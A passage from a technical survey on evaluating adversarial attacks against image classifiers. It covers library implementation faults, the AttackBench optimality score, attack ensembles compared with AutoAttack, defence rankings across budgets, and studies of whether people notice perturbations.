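| AdvLib | 100% | 99.9% |
| CleverHans | 100% | 99.2% |
| Torchattacks | 100% | 72.9% |
| ART | 99.5% | 61.2% |

A trial on an undefended model would not have revealed the problem. The Torchattacks version had more than its default 50 steps here but used only about 550 forward passes per image on the adversarially trained model, perhaps because the batch rule ended its runs early. ART's version computes the gradients of two logits separately instead of the gradient of their difference, so each step needs an extra backward pass and the queries run out sooner.

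Restarts had a similar effect on ART's version of APGD, which makes five random starts by default, while the original code makes one. AttackBench looks for the smallest successful ε within the query limit, and the extra starts used up the queries before the search reached small values of ε. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, the score for how close an attack comes to the best known perturbations fell from 90.9% to 26%. Five starts are not an error in themselves and could help with more queries.

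An attack's original code isn't always the best version either. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues point to the loss as the reason, since the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used DLR.

Counting an attack's queries can reveal a failure that isn't clear from its success rate. In the main tests, the Torchattacks version of APGD made only one forward pass and no backward passes, yet it had a success rate of 5.2% on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, presumably from images that the model already misclassified. In a separate ℓ∞ test with one image per batch, the same library's APGD made about 800 forward passes and matched the original code, so the fault seems to depend on how the images are batched.

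Crashes do less harm because the tester notices them. Cinà and colleagues list three:

- The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks crashes if a label equals the number of classes.
- The ℓ0 version of FMN in Foolbox can crash during its projection.

They also found that only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a different ε for each image. A search for the smallest budget needs this to run on whole batches. *Evaluating the Evaluators* adds that public libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and advises testers to audit an implementation before relying on it.

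### A checklist for reading claimed norms

1. **Scale:** Look for the pixel range and the image size. For ℓ2, check whether the figure is squared, and for ℓ0, whether it counts pixels or coordinates.
2. **Average:** Find out which images it covers. Failed attacks should not count as zero, and images that the model already misclassified need separate treatment.
3. **Validity:** Check that the norms and success rates describe 8-bit images after rounding. Be especially careful if the average change per coordinate is below half a step, or 0.002.
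4. **Selection:** Check that the attack kept its best result.
5. **Code:** Look for the library, its version and every setting that differs from the default, including the loss, the number of steps and restarts, and the search over c.
6. **Search:** Look for evidence that the loss had stopped falling and that the attack succeeded on every image once the size limit was gone.

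## Comparing the perturbation sizes that attacks find

Once the perturbations have passed these checks, a tester can ask which attack found smaller ones. The ranking of two attacks may depend on the statistic, because success at one ε, the mean norm and the median norm describe different parts of the results.

Suppose attacks A and B both run on three images that the model classifies correctly. The table gives the norm that each attack needs to change the label:

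| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Attack B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.4 |
| Better of the two | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

At ε = 0.25, A succeeds on one image and B on none. At ε = 0.45, A still succeeds on one image, while B succeeds on two. B also has the lower median and mean.

A success rate is a single point on the robustness–perturbation curve, and the median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed. Neither would change if A needed a norm of 9 on the third image instead of 0.9, but the mean would rise to 3.2. The mean is also undefined if an attack fails on some images, and leaving out the failures can make a worse attack look better. If A had found nothing on the third image, its mean over the other two would be 0.35, lower than B's 0.43.

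### A score for the whole curve

AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, scores an attack on its whole curve. For each image, it takes the smallest norm that any attack in the benchmark found. These norms define a curve of their own, the attack frontier, and no attack in the pool can do better than this curve at any ε. The optimality score compares areas under the two curves:

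optimality = (ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the frontier).

Here ρ is the accuracy on unperturbed images, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas cover budgets from 0 to ε₀. An attack scores 1 if it matches the frontier on every image and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀.

In the example, ρ is 1 and the frontier reaches zero at ε₀ = 0.6. Under attack A, robust accuracy is 1 up to a budget of 0.2, then 2/3 up to 0.5, then 1/3. The areas are:

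- Attack A: 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.433
- Attack B: 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.433
- Frontier: 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.400

Both attacks therefore score (0.6 − 0.433) / (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.83.

B loses its advantage because the areas stop at 0.6, so A's norm of 0.9 counts as 0.6. A failure to find a perturbation would count the same. This lets the score cover attacks that sometimes fail, but it doesn't distinguish a failure from a perturbation that is somewhat too large.

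The hardest image sets the scale for the scores. If we add a fourth image on which both attacks need a norm of 3, ε₀ rises to 3 and A's 0.9 counts in full. The scores become 0.95 for A and 0.99 for B, although neither attack's results on the first three images have changed. Scores near 1 can therefore be partly due to one very hard image, and two attacks with similar high scores can differ more on typical images.

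### Equal query limits

Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 queries per image. Giving every attack the same number of iterations would not make the comparison fair, because an iteration of DDN takes two queries, while other attacks restart several times or search over a setting such as c. When an attack reaches the query limit, the wrapper around the model returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack's code can run to its end without finding anything new.

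Fixed-budget attacks also need a search over ε before their norms can be compared with those of minimum-norm attacks. AttackBench divides the 2,000 queries among ten runs at different budgets. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has had both outcomes, then tests midpoints. In ℓ2 the search starts at ε = 1. If the smallest budget at which the attack works is 0.4, the runs at 1 and 0.5 succeed and the run at 0.25 fails. The seven remaining runs narrow the interval to about 0.002. Each run has only about 100 iterations, because using more runs to locate ε precisely leaves fewer iterations for the attack at each ε.

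The benchmark covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, counting each norm separately: 6 in ℓ0, 21 in ℓ1, 42 in ℓ2 and 33 in ℓ∞. Cinà and colleagues ran them on the full CIFAR-10 test set against five models:

- an undefended WideResNet-28-10;
- a model with a certified defence, which comes with a proof of robustness;
- an adversarially trained model meant to resist unfamiliar attacks;
- a k-winners-take-all model, whose gradients are misleading;
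- a model adversarially trained with augmented data.

The ImageNet experiments used 5,000 images, an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained models, and left out many implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10. Attacks kept their default settings. The main exception was the Carlini–Wagner attack, because its usual search over c would not fit into 2,000 queries.

### The leading attacks

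The table gives the average optimality over the models, in per cent:

| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero, 99.8 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 90.9 | APGD, 98.0 |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9 | APGD, 92.9 | DDN, at least 98.1 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD-T, 97.6 | APGD, 97.5 | APGD-T, 99.2 |

APGD-T runs APGD against several target classes and keeps the best result. PDPGD is a primal–dual attack that adjusts the relative weight of misclassification and perturbation size as it runs.

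Scores for different norms are not comparable. The ℓ0 frontier comes from six implementations, and σ-zero's score of 98.4 means it found most of that frontier itself. The ℓ2 frontier comes from 42 implementations, so each attack has more competitors that could find a smaller perturbation. Some of the benchmark's authors also developed σ-zero, DDN or FMN, although they ran competing attacks under the same limit and released their code.

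The lead in ℓ1 and ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 is small or nonexistent, so speed may decide which attack to use. On ImageNet in ℓ1, PDPGD came within a point of APGD in about a third of the time (339 seconds against 1,086), even though it made more queries. Cinà and colleagues attribute the difference to APGD's original code and the search over ε. Attacks that make the same number of queries can therefore have different running times. VFGA, an ℓ0 attack that stops early, is faster still but succeeded on only 63.6% of ImageNet images.

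Almost all the leading attacks rescale the gradient, so its original size does not determine the step size, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. This is only a pattern among the leading attacks, and testing the effect of either feature would require changing one feature of an attack at a time.

### Penalty, projection and adaptive methods

Averaging the published scores over the five CIFAR-10 models, and taking the best library for each attack, gives the following comparison:

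| Method | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with a search over c | EAD, 70 | Carlini–Wagner, 82 | Carlini–Wagner, 63 |
| Projection with a search over ε | APGD, 91 | APGD, 93 | APGD-T, 98 |
| Adaptive norm constraint | FMN, 90 | DDN, 93 | FMN, 90 |
| Weight adjusted during the run | PDPGD, 93 | PDGD, 92 | PDPGD, 91 |

Penalty attacks that search over c do worst in all three norms, partly because of the query limit. The default Carlini–Wagner search described earlier takes 18,000 queries per image, nine times what AttackBench allows. The ℓ2 gap between Carlini–Wagner and DDN also varies by model. They score 96.0 and 98.0 on the undefended network, but 58 and 89 on the model with a certified defence, which alone accounts for more than half of the difference between their averages. On ImageNet in ℓ1, EAD reaches 90.7.

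Projection, an adaptive constraint and an adjusted weight all work well in ℓ1 and ℓ2. Projection is clearly ahead only in ℓ∞, and even there the margin is about seven points.

Averages also hide attacks that do very well on most models but badly on one. ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack, has the top ℓ2 score on the model trained with augmented data (98.4) and ties for first on the undefended model (98.9). It scores 37.6 on the k-winners-take-all model, and its average is 76. FAB scores 1.2 on the k-winners-take-all model and between 86 and 97 on the other four. Noisy gradients are a likely cause of FAB's low score, because its steps depend on a linear estimate of the boundary. A tester who knows that a model's gradients are well behaved has good reason to consider both attacks despite their averages.

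### How much the implementation matters

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of method. The next table gives average ℓ2 scores on CIFAR-10, using only implementations that succeeded on at least 93% of images for every model:

| Attack | Best implementation | Worst implementation |
|---|---|---|
| BIM, the iterated form of FGSM | Foolbox, 88 | ART, 23 |
| FMN | AdvLib, 91 | Foolbox, 54 |
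| PGD | Torchattacks, 83 | AdvLib, 55 |
| APGD | Original code, 93 | ART, 72 |

The two versions of FMN differ by 37 points, more than three times the ℓ2 gap between DDN and Carlini–Wagner. No library is consistently best. AdvLib has the best version of FMN but the worst of PGD, while Foolbox has the best version of BIM but the worst of FMN. A high success rate does not rule out a poor implementation, because an attack can change every label and still return perturbations that are much too large.

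Some differences come from design choices rather than faults. AdvLib has two versions of DDN. One is labelled NQ, presumably for "not quantised", because it doesn't round to 256 levels. On the model meant to resist unfamiliar attacks, NQ scores 98.0 and the other version scores 82.4. On the model trained with augmented data, they score 96.6 and 96.3. If NQ does mean "not quantised", the ranking favours attacks whose images a tester may still have to round.

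The table deliberately omits results with low success rates. In ℓ2, the Torchattacks version of APGD that made no backward passes still has a published score of 66.2 on the undefended CIFAR-10 model. If its few successes were all on images that the model already misclassified, the formula would give a score of zero. The published scores of attacks that often fail therefore need checking against the raw norms. This problem should hardly affect the leading attacks, which succeeded on nearly every image.

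### Combining attacks

*Evaluating the Evaluators* finds that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently outperform the other attacks, but none of them reaches the frontier on every model. A tester can get closer to the frontier by running several attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation found for each image. In the three-image example, attacks A and B score 0.83 each and 1 when combined this way.

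The standard ensemble is AutoAttack, which tests one ε at a time. It runs APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the DLR loss, FAB, and Square, which uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified, so testing a robust model takes more queries than testing a weak one. RobustBench publicly ranks robust models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed ε. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness.

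In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks instead, so that one evaluation gives the whole curve. They use seven attacks: PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero and a new version of APGD that adjusts its perturbation limit during the run. Not all seven are available in every norm. They add random restarts and runs aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Each run may use up to 1,000 queries.

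They choose the ensemble greedily. Starting with no attacks, they repeatedly add a run or extend an existing one, choosing the change that raises average optimality most per additional query, until the total reaches the limit. They save the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller one, so a tester can begin with 4,000 queries and continue later.

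The best single attack may not be in the best ensemble. The ℓ2 ensembles leave out DDN, which led AttackBench's ℓ2 ranking, and include ALMA, which had a much lower average there. An attack helps an ensemble when it finds small perturbations where the others do not, and where it fails, it only adds queries. The two studies used different models and pools of attacks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

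Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model. Average optimality differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups, so the ensembles performed about as well on models that weren't used to choose them.

The table shows on how many of the 13 held-out models the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. The reference ε is AutoAttack's usual budget. On CIFAR-10 it is 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞, and on ImageNet it is 40, 3 and 4/255 respectively.

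| Norm | Optimality over the curve | Robust accuracy at the reference ε | Mean difference in robust accuracy at 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8, 12, 13 | 2, 7, 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12, 12, 12 | 13, 13, 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 9, 10, 10 | 4, 5, 5 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack, so the ensembles are stronger in ℓ2 at every query limit. Their largest ℓ2 gain was on an ImageNet model whose robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under an ensemble. In ℓ1, the ensembles are stronger at the reference ε only with more queries. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the reference ε, by an average of two images in 1,000.

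The comparison over the whole curve is less favourable to AutoAttack than the one at a single ε, partly because AutoAttack doesn't return minimum norms. Scionis and colleagues therefore ran it at ten values of ε for each model and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve bends upwards, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker. This could matter in ℓ∞, where most scores differ by only a few tenths of a point. The ensemble's attacks also come from the same pool that was used to compute the frontier.

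The attacks also differ in how many queries they need. On the held-out models, AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 queries per image at the reference ε. It needs far fewer queries than a 12,000-query ensemble if the tester wants one point on a weak model's curve. For the whole curve, the tester has to run AutoAttack again at every ε, while the ensemble's query count stays fixed. The 12,000 queries do not include the work of choosing the ensemble, which required running the whole pool on the 17 training models.

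### Rankings of defences that change with ε

The curves of two defences can cross, so the model that is more robust at one budget may be less robust at another. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences at ten values of ε. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 changed rank by at least five places. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, all ten defences changed rank by at least two places.

One crossing is between the curves of a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together and a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks alone. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the ℓ∞-only model has a robust accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 58.9% for the jointly trained model. The jointly trained model does better at larger budgets and is slightly ahead when the whole curve is taken into account.

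Despite these shifts, the ranking can be stable near the usual ε. A defence can move many places over the full range of ε but keep much the same position between, say, 6/255 and 10/255. At a very small ε, the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unperturbed images. At a very large ε, most models have little robust accuracy left, so a few images can determine the order. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair in ℓ∞ that changed order solely at budgets above the reference.

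To avoid choosing an ε, they propose the Defense Optimality Index, which divides the area under a defence's curve by the area under a defence frontier. For each image, the frontier takes the largest norm that any defence in the pool requires. On CIFAR-10, the model ranked first in ℓ∞ comes 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. A model trained against ℓ1 attacks comes first in ℓ1, third in ℓ0 and ℓ2, and 16th in ℓ∞. The choice of norm therefore affects the ranking at least as much as the choice of ε does.

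The index still depends on a choice of budgets, because it gives equal weight to every ε up to the point where the defence frontier reaches zero. The hardest image determines that point, and the range may include perturbations large enough to change the correct label. For a tester who cares mainly about small perturbations, the small-ε part of the curve is more useful than the total area.

### Upper bounds and the pool of attacks

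Every norm on the frontier is only an upper bound on the true minimum, whether the pool contains one attack implementation or a hundred. More attacks or more queries can only lower the measured curve or leave it unchanged, and a lower bound on the minimum requires a proof.

Scionis and colleagues use this to save queries. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new defence, since further queries can only lower its curve. This shows which defence does better under that ensemble, but it does not prove that the established defence is more robust, because its curve is also an upper bound and a different attack might lower it further.

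The optimality score has a similar limitation. A score of 1 means that no other attack in the pool found a smaller perturbation on any image, so a weak pool can produce high scores. Adding an attack can even change the ranking of the others. Suppose a third attack joins A and B, does no better than they do on the first two images, and needs 0.45 on the third. The frontier now reaches zero at 0.45 instead of 0.6. A's score stays at 0.83, but B's falls to 0.67 because the score no longer credits B's smaller norm on the third image. Anyone publishing a score should therefore also report the attacks in the pool and the query limit.

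The kinds of attack in the pool matter as well as their number. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks and does not faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. AutoAttack partly avoids this problem because its Square attack needs no gradients, but neither ensemble replaces an attack written for the specific defence.

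### When a fixed ε is the better choice

A fixed ε suits a stated threat model, which is a description of what the attacker may do. If a model must withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, the relevant figure is its robust accuracy at 8/255. Higher accuracy at 16/255 does not help a defence meet that requirement, and averaging over the curve could hide a failure at 8/255.

Using the same ε also lets testers compare a new defence with published results without attacking every earlier model again. With an area-based index, adding a stronger defence to the pool can lower the score of every other defence, so published scores can become outdated. Scionis and colleagues address this by releasing a fixed reference pool, which is a convention, like a standard ε.

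A fixed-budget attack can also save computation, especially on weak models, by stopping at the first success, whereas a minimum-norm attack continues to shrink a perturbation that is already within the budget ε. The tester should set ε before seeing the results, to avoid choosing the point on the curve where a favoured model does best.

### Which method to use

AutoAttack is a sensible starting point for testing a model against a stated ε in ℓ∞. In ℓ2 the minimum-norm ensemble is stronger even with 4,000 queries, and in ℓ1 it is worth using if the tester can run 12,000. When it is important not to miss a vulnerability, the tester can run both and count an image as robust only if neither attack changes its label.

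σ-zero is the clear choice for finding the smallest perturbation with a single attack in ℓ0. In ℓ2, DDN matches APGD's score without a search over ε. PDPGD is a good choice in ℓ1 when time is short, and APGD with a search over ε is the strongest in ℓ∞. These choices assume that the tester uses one of the better implementations of each attack. Carlini–Wagner and EAD are still useful for comparing with older results if the tester allows enough queries for the search over c.

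To compare defences without a stated ε, the tester should run the same minimum-norm ensemble on all of them, with the same images and query limit, and publish the curves. To compare a new attack with existing ones, the tester should use the best available code for each existing attack, count every forward and backward pass, and include both undefended and robust models. Publishing the smallest norm found for each image lets others recompute the frontier when a better attack appears.

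## Whether people notice the change

A norm measures how much an image has changed, but it doesn't measure what a person sees. A person might distinguish the changed image from the original when shown both, recognise it as altered when shown it alone, or give it a different label. A test of one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a viewer can notice grain all over a photograph of a dog and still call it a dog.

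### Why equal norms can look different

The eye is more sensitive to some colours than to others. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, show this with a plain green patch whose red, green and blue intensities are 15, 240 and 15 out of 255. They add random noise of up to 15 steps to the green channel of one copy and the same noise to the blue channel of another. The two perturbations have the same size in every norm, but only the noise in the green channel is visible.

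Noise that is hard to see in grass or fur also stands out against a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) describes one attack that avoids changing smooth regions for this reason, and another that limits the change in perceived colour.

Image size also matters, because the same ℓ2 norm spread over more pixels changes each of them less. Enlarging a small image on screen makes each changed pixel bigger.

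Conversely, a change that people hardly see can have a large norm. If the left half of a 32×32 colour image is black and the right half is white, moving the edge one pixel to the right changes a column of 32 pixels from white to black, so 96 coordinates change by the full range. The ℓ∞ norm of this change is 1 and the ℓ2 norm is √96, or about 9.8, almost twenty times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

The same is true of real photographs. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-10 images that earlier researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. A network classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck, though to a person each image looked much like the original. In both cases at least 3,010 of the 3,072 coordinates had changed, and the change had an ℓ2 norm of at least 15.83 and an ℓ∞ norm of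 at least 0.87. Changes this large are outside the ordinary budget of an attack, so the attack would never find these images.

### Small norms that change people's answers

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether keeping a perturbation's norm small guarantees that the image still looks like the same thing. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unchanged images, a second saw adversarial examples meant to fool only the network, and a third saw images with perturbations of about the same norm meant to mislead people as well. Nobody saw two versions of the same image, so participants couldn't compare them.

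For the ℓ0 test, a member of the team edited handwritten digits in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible until the digit looked like another one and the network also got it wrong. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, a program made both sets of adversarial images from CIFAR-10 photographs. It kept the structural similarity to the original high for the second group and low for the third. The table gives the average share of correct labels:

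| Norm and size | Unchanged | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 4–5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Changing about 35 pixels made people misread nearly every digit, and they were confident in their wrong answers. A bound on the norm therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that the original label is still right.

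The photograph results are weaker evidence about the budgets in common use, which are smaller. An ℓ2 norm of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5, and it exceeds 3.61, the distance between the two closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes. An ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to mislead people at lower limits. They also asked people only to label the images, so the 89% in the ℓ2 row means that most people still recognised the object, though they may still have noticed the change.

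### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Many authors report measures of image quality alongside the norm. The oldest of them, the peak signal-to-noise ratio or PSNR, adds no information to an ℓ2 norm. On a scale from 0 to 1 it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(d / ‖δ‖₂²),

measured in decibels, where a higher value means a smaller change. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so a norm of 0.89 gives 52.8 dB. Li and colleagues report 52.93 dB for PGD-Imp at that mean norm, and the small difference arises because they averaged over images. Halving the norm always adds 6 dB. On a 32×32 image, the same norm of 0.89 gives only 35.9 dB, so a PSNR without an image size is hard to interpret in terms of the norm.

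The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of two images. appliedAI, a German AI organisation, gives the formula as

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)),

where μ is the mean intensity, σ² the variance, σₓᵧ the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Programs usually compute it in many small regions and average the results. Identical images score 1.

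SSIM accounts for texture by penalising the same noise less in textured regions than in smooth ones. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 (about 5/255) to two regions of equal size, so that the ℓ2 norm of the noise is the same in both. With the usual C₂ of 0.0009, SSIM falls to 0.73 in a nearly smooth region with a standard deviation of 0.01, but only to 0.995 in a strongly textured region with a standard deviation of 0.2.

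SSIM also sometimes misrepresents how similar two images look. Sharif and colleagues found that it was only 0.36 for the slightly transformed horse. They also found that a portrait altered to show another person's face was more similar to the original by this measure (0.95) than a noisy copy of the original was (0.87).

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the activations, or intermediate outputs, that the two images produce in the layers of a neural network image classifier. It scales the activations at each position to length 1, so that only their pattern counts, and measures how far apart the two sets are. The standard version also weights the activations, using weights fitted to human judgements. People saw an image with two distorted copies and chose the copy that looked closer to it.

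LPIPS values from different papers may not be comparable. The standard version sums weighted squared differences, while *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses the Euclidean distance without the learned weights. A value of 0.5 in that version corresponds to 0.25 after squaring, before any weighting. The scale also depends on which network is used to compute LPIPS.

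Since LPIPS relies on a neural network, an adversarial perturbation can distort its scores. appliedAI tested this with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 against a VGG classifier. As a control, they added perturbations made for other images to each photograph. These fooled the classifier only 7% of the time, compared with 99% for the real adversarial examples. When LPIPS also used a VGG network, it scored the real adversarial examples as further from the originals than the controls were. When it used AlexNet, an older classifier, the two sets of scores were nearly the same, with the gap between their distributions falling from 0.181 to 0.005.

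Wasserstein attacks, which limit how much intensity moves across the image and how far, affected LPIPS scores even when these were computed with a different network. appliedAI conclude that surveys of people are still necessary. They admit that the control isn't perfect, because noise made for one photograph may be more visible on another. Still, a tester who reports LPIPS should at least avoid computing it with the network under attack.

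### Penalising colour distance

Zhao and colleagues build a model of colour vision into the attack. They use CIEDE2000, a standard formula for the difference between two colours. It combines differences in lightness, colour strength and hue, with corrections from large studies of human vision. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally can't see a difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance.

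These thresholds apply to a pair of colours. For a whole image, Zhao and colleagues compute the colour difference at every pixel and take the Euclidean norm of these differences. Their first attack, PerC-C&W, replaces the ℓ2 penalty in the Carlini–Wagner attack with this norm, so it still needs a search over the penalty weight.

PerC-AL avoids that search by alternating between two goals, much as DDN does:

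1. If the model still classifies the image correctly, step along the gradient that makes it wrong.
2. If the model is already wrong, step along the gradient that reduces the colour distance.
3. Clip the image to the valid range and round it to 8-bit levels.
4. At the end, return the successful image with the smallest colour distance.

The attacks were tested on 1,000 photographs of 299×299 pixels, with a target class for each. All the attacks below succeeded on every image. The last column divides the total colour distance by 299, the square root of the number of pixels, to give a typical value per pixel.

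| Attack | ℓ2 norm | Largest change (steps of 255) | Total colour distance | Per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114 | 0.38 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.6 | 112 | 0.37 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.6 | 68 | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.0 | 57 | 0.19 |

PerC-AL's perturbations are 38% larger than DDN's in ℓ2 norm but have about half the colour distance. All four typical values are well below 1, but a perturbation concentrated on a few pixels could still be visible.

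The difference matters more when the attacker wants the model to be wrong with high confidence. In an untargeted attack with the confidence parameter κ at 40, the typical colour distance per pixel was 0.39 for PerC-AL, 0.81 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.93 for the iterated sign attack, which changes pixels everywhere. Zhao and colleagues also say this, and they don't claim a dramatic improvement when the perturbation is already small.

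Colour distance doesn't account for texture, so they also tried a version that does. It measures the variation in each 3×3 square of pixels, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and reduces the colour distance by that fraction. A change in a region with a value of 0.8 counts a fifth as much as the same change in a flat region. This moved the perturbation out of the smooth areas in their sample images. Neither colour distance nor an ordinary norm worked well in smooth areas with pale or greyish colours.

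Zhao and colleagues support these claims with CIEDE2000 scores and sample pictures, not with a test on viewers. The scores alone are weak evidence, because we would expect an attack that minimises a measure to do well on it.

### Limiting LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues limit the LPIPS distance instead of a norm. Besides the lack of a simple projection, even the best direction for a step is hard to find. Their first attack, perceptual PGD, treats both the loss and the network's activations as linear near the current image. If g is the gradient of the loss and J is the matrix of rates at which the activations change with each coordinate, the best step points along

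(JᵀJ)⁻¹g.

Limiting perceptual distance shifts the best step toward the coordinates that affect that distance least. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4), as in the earlier example, and the activations react twice as strongly to the second coordinate as to the first. The best step then points along (3, 1) instead of (3, 4). It removes 3.6 units of margin per unit of perceptual distance, while a step along the gradient removes 2.9.

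For an image, J is too large to invert, so the attack approximates the step with the conjugate gradient method. It then uses another approximate procedure to bring the image back to the LPIPS limit.

The second attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack or LPA, maximises

loss − λ · max(0, LPIPS distance − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the limit, so LPA, like PGD, does not minimise the perturbation once it is within ε. LPA adjusts λ during the search, as Carlini and Wagner adjust c. General solvers such as PyGRANSO can also handle this kind of limit, as Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*.

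Laidlaw and colleagues tested their measure on people. Online participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then another image for a second. They had to say whether the two images were the same. The study covered seven kinds of attack, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, spatial distortions and colour changes, at three strengths each. It collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

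LPIPS with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with people's answers and did better than the ℓ2 norm. The correlation is between averages for each attack and strength, so it supports using LPIPS to compare kinds of attack, but doesn't establish that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice the change in a particular image.

The study also made it possible to compare attacks at roughly equal visibility. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks was 55.7% accurate under an ℓ∞ attack, but 3.7% under an ℓ2 attack, 4.6% under a spatial distortion and 0% under LPA. High robust accuracy in one norm is therefore weak evidence of robustness to other changes that people would find about as hard to see.

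### What viewers notice at common budgets

In the largest recent study, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether an attacker had changed photographs of birds. Each person judged 50 images, which were ten 224×224 photographs shown in their original form and with ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People mostly missed the change at the lowest budgets, but most spotted it at 4/255 and over 80% did at 8/255.

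These viewers had been shown examples of weak and strong perturbations, knew what to look for and saw the same photograph several times, so a casual viewer would probably notice less. Even so, the result makes it hard to call 8/255 imperceptible on photographs of this size. Redgrave and Czajka argue that perturbations this visible may not count as truly successful attacks, and that robustness at small budgets matters more.

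People found the changes harder to see in a study of portraits. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) covers perturbations meant to stop image generators from imitating a person's photographs. Twenty-six volunteers compared 30 pairs of faces at each budget and could answer that the two images were the same. The paper calls the pairs at 4/255 perceptually indistinguishable. The bird study used different pictures, a different attack and a different question, so a perturbation of 4/255 can be easier to see in one study than in another.

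Attacks with the same perturbation budget can differ greatly in how noticeable their changes are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares four attacks on models that process images and text, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Ten people each saw ten images from every attack and chose the 20 that looked most perturbed. They chose 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack.

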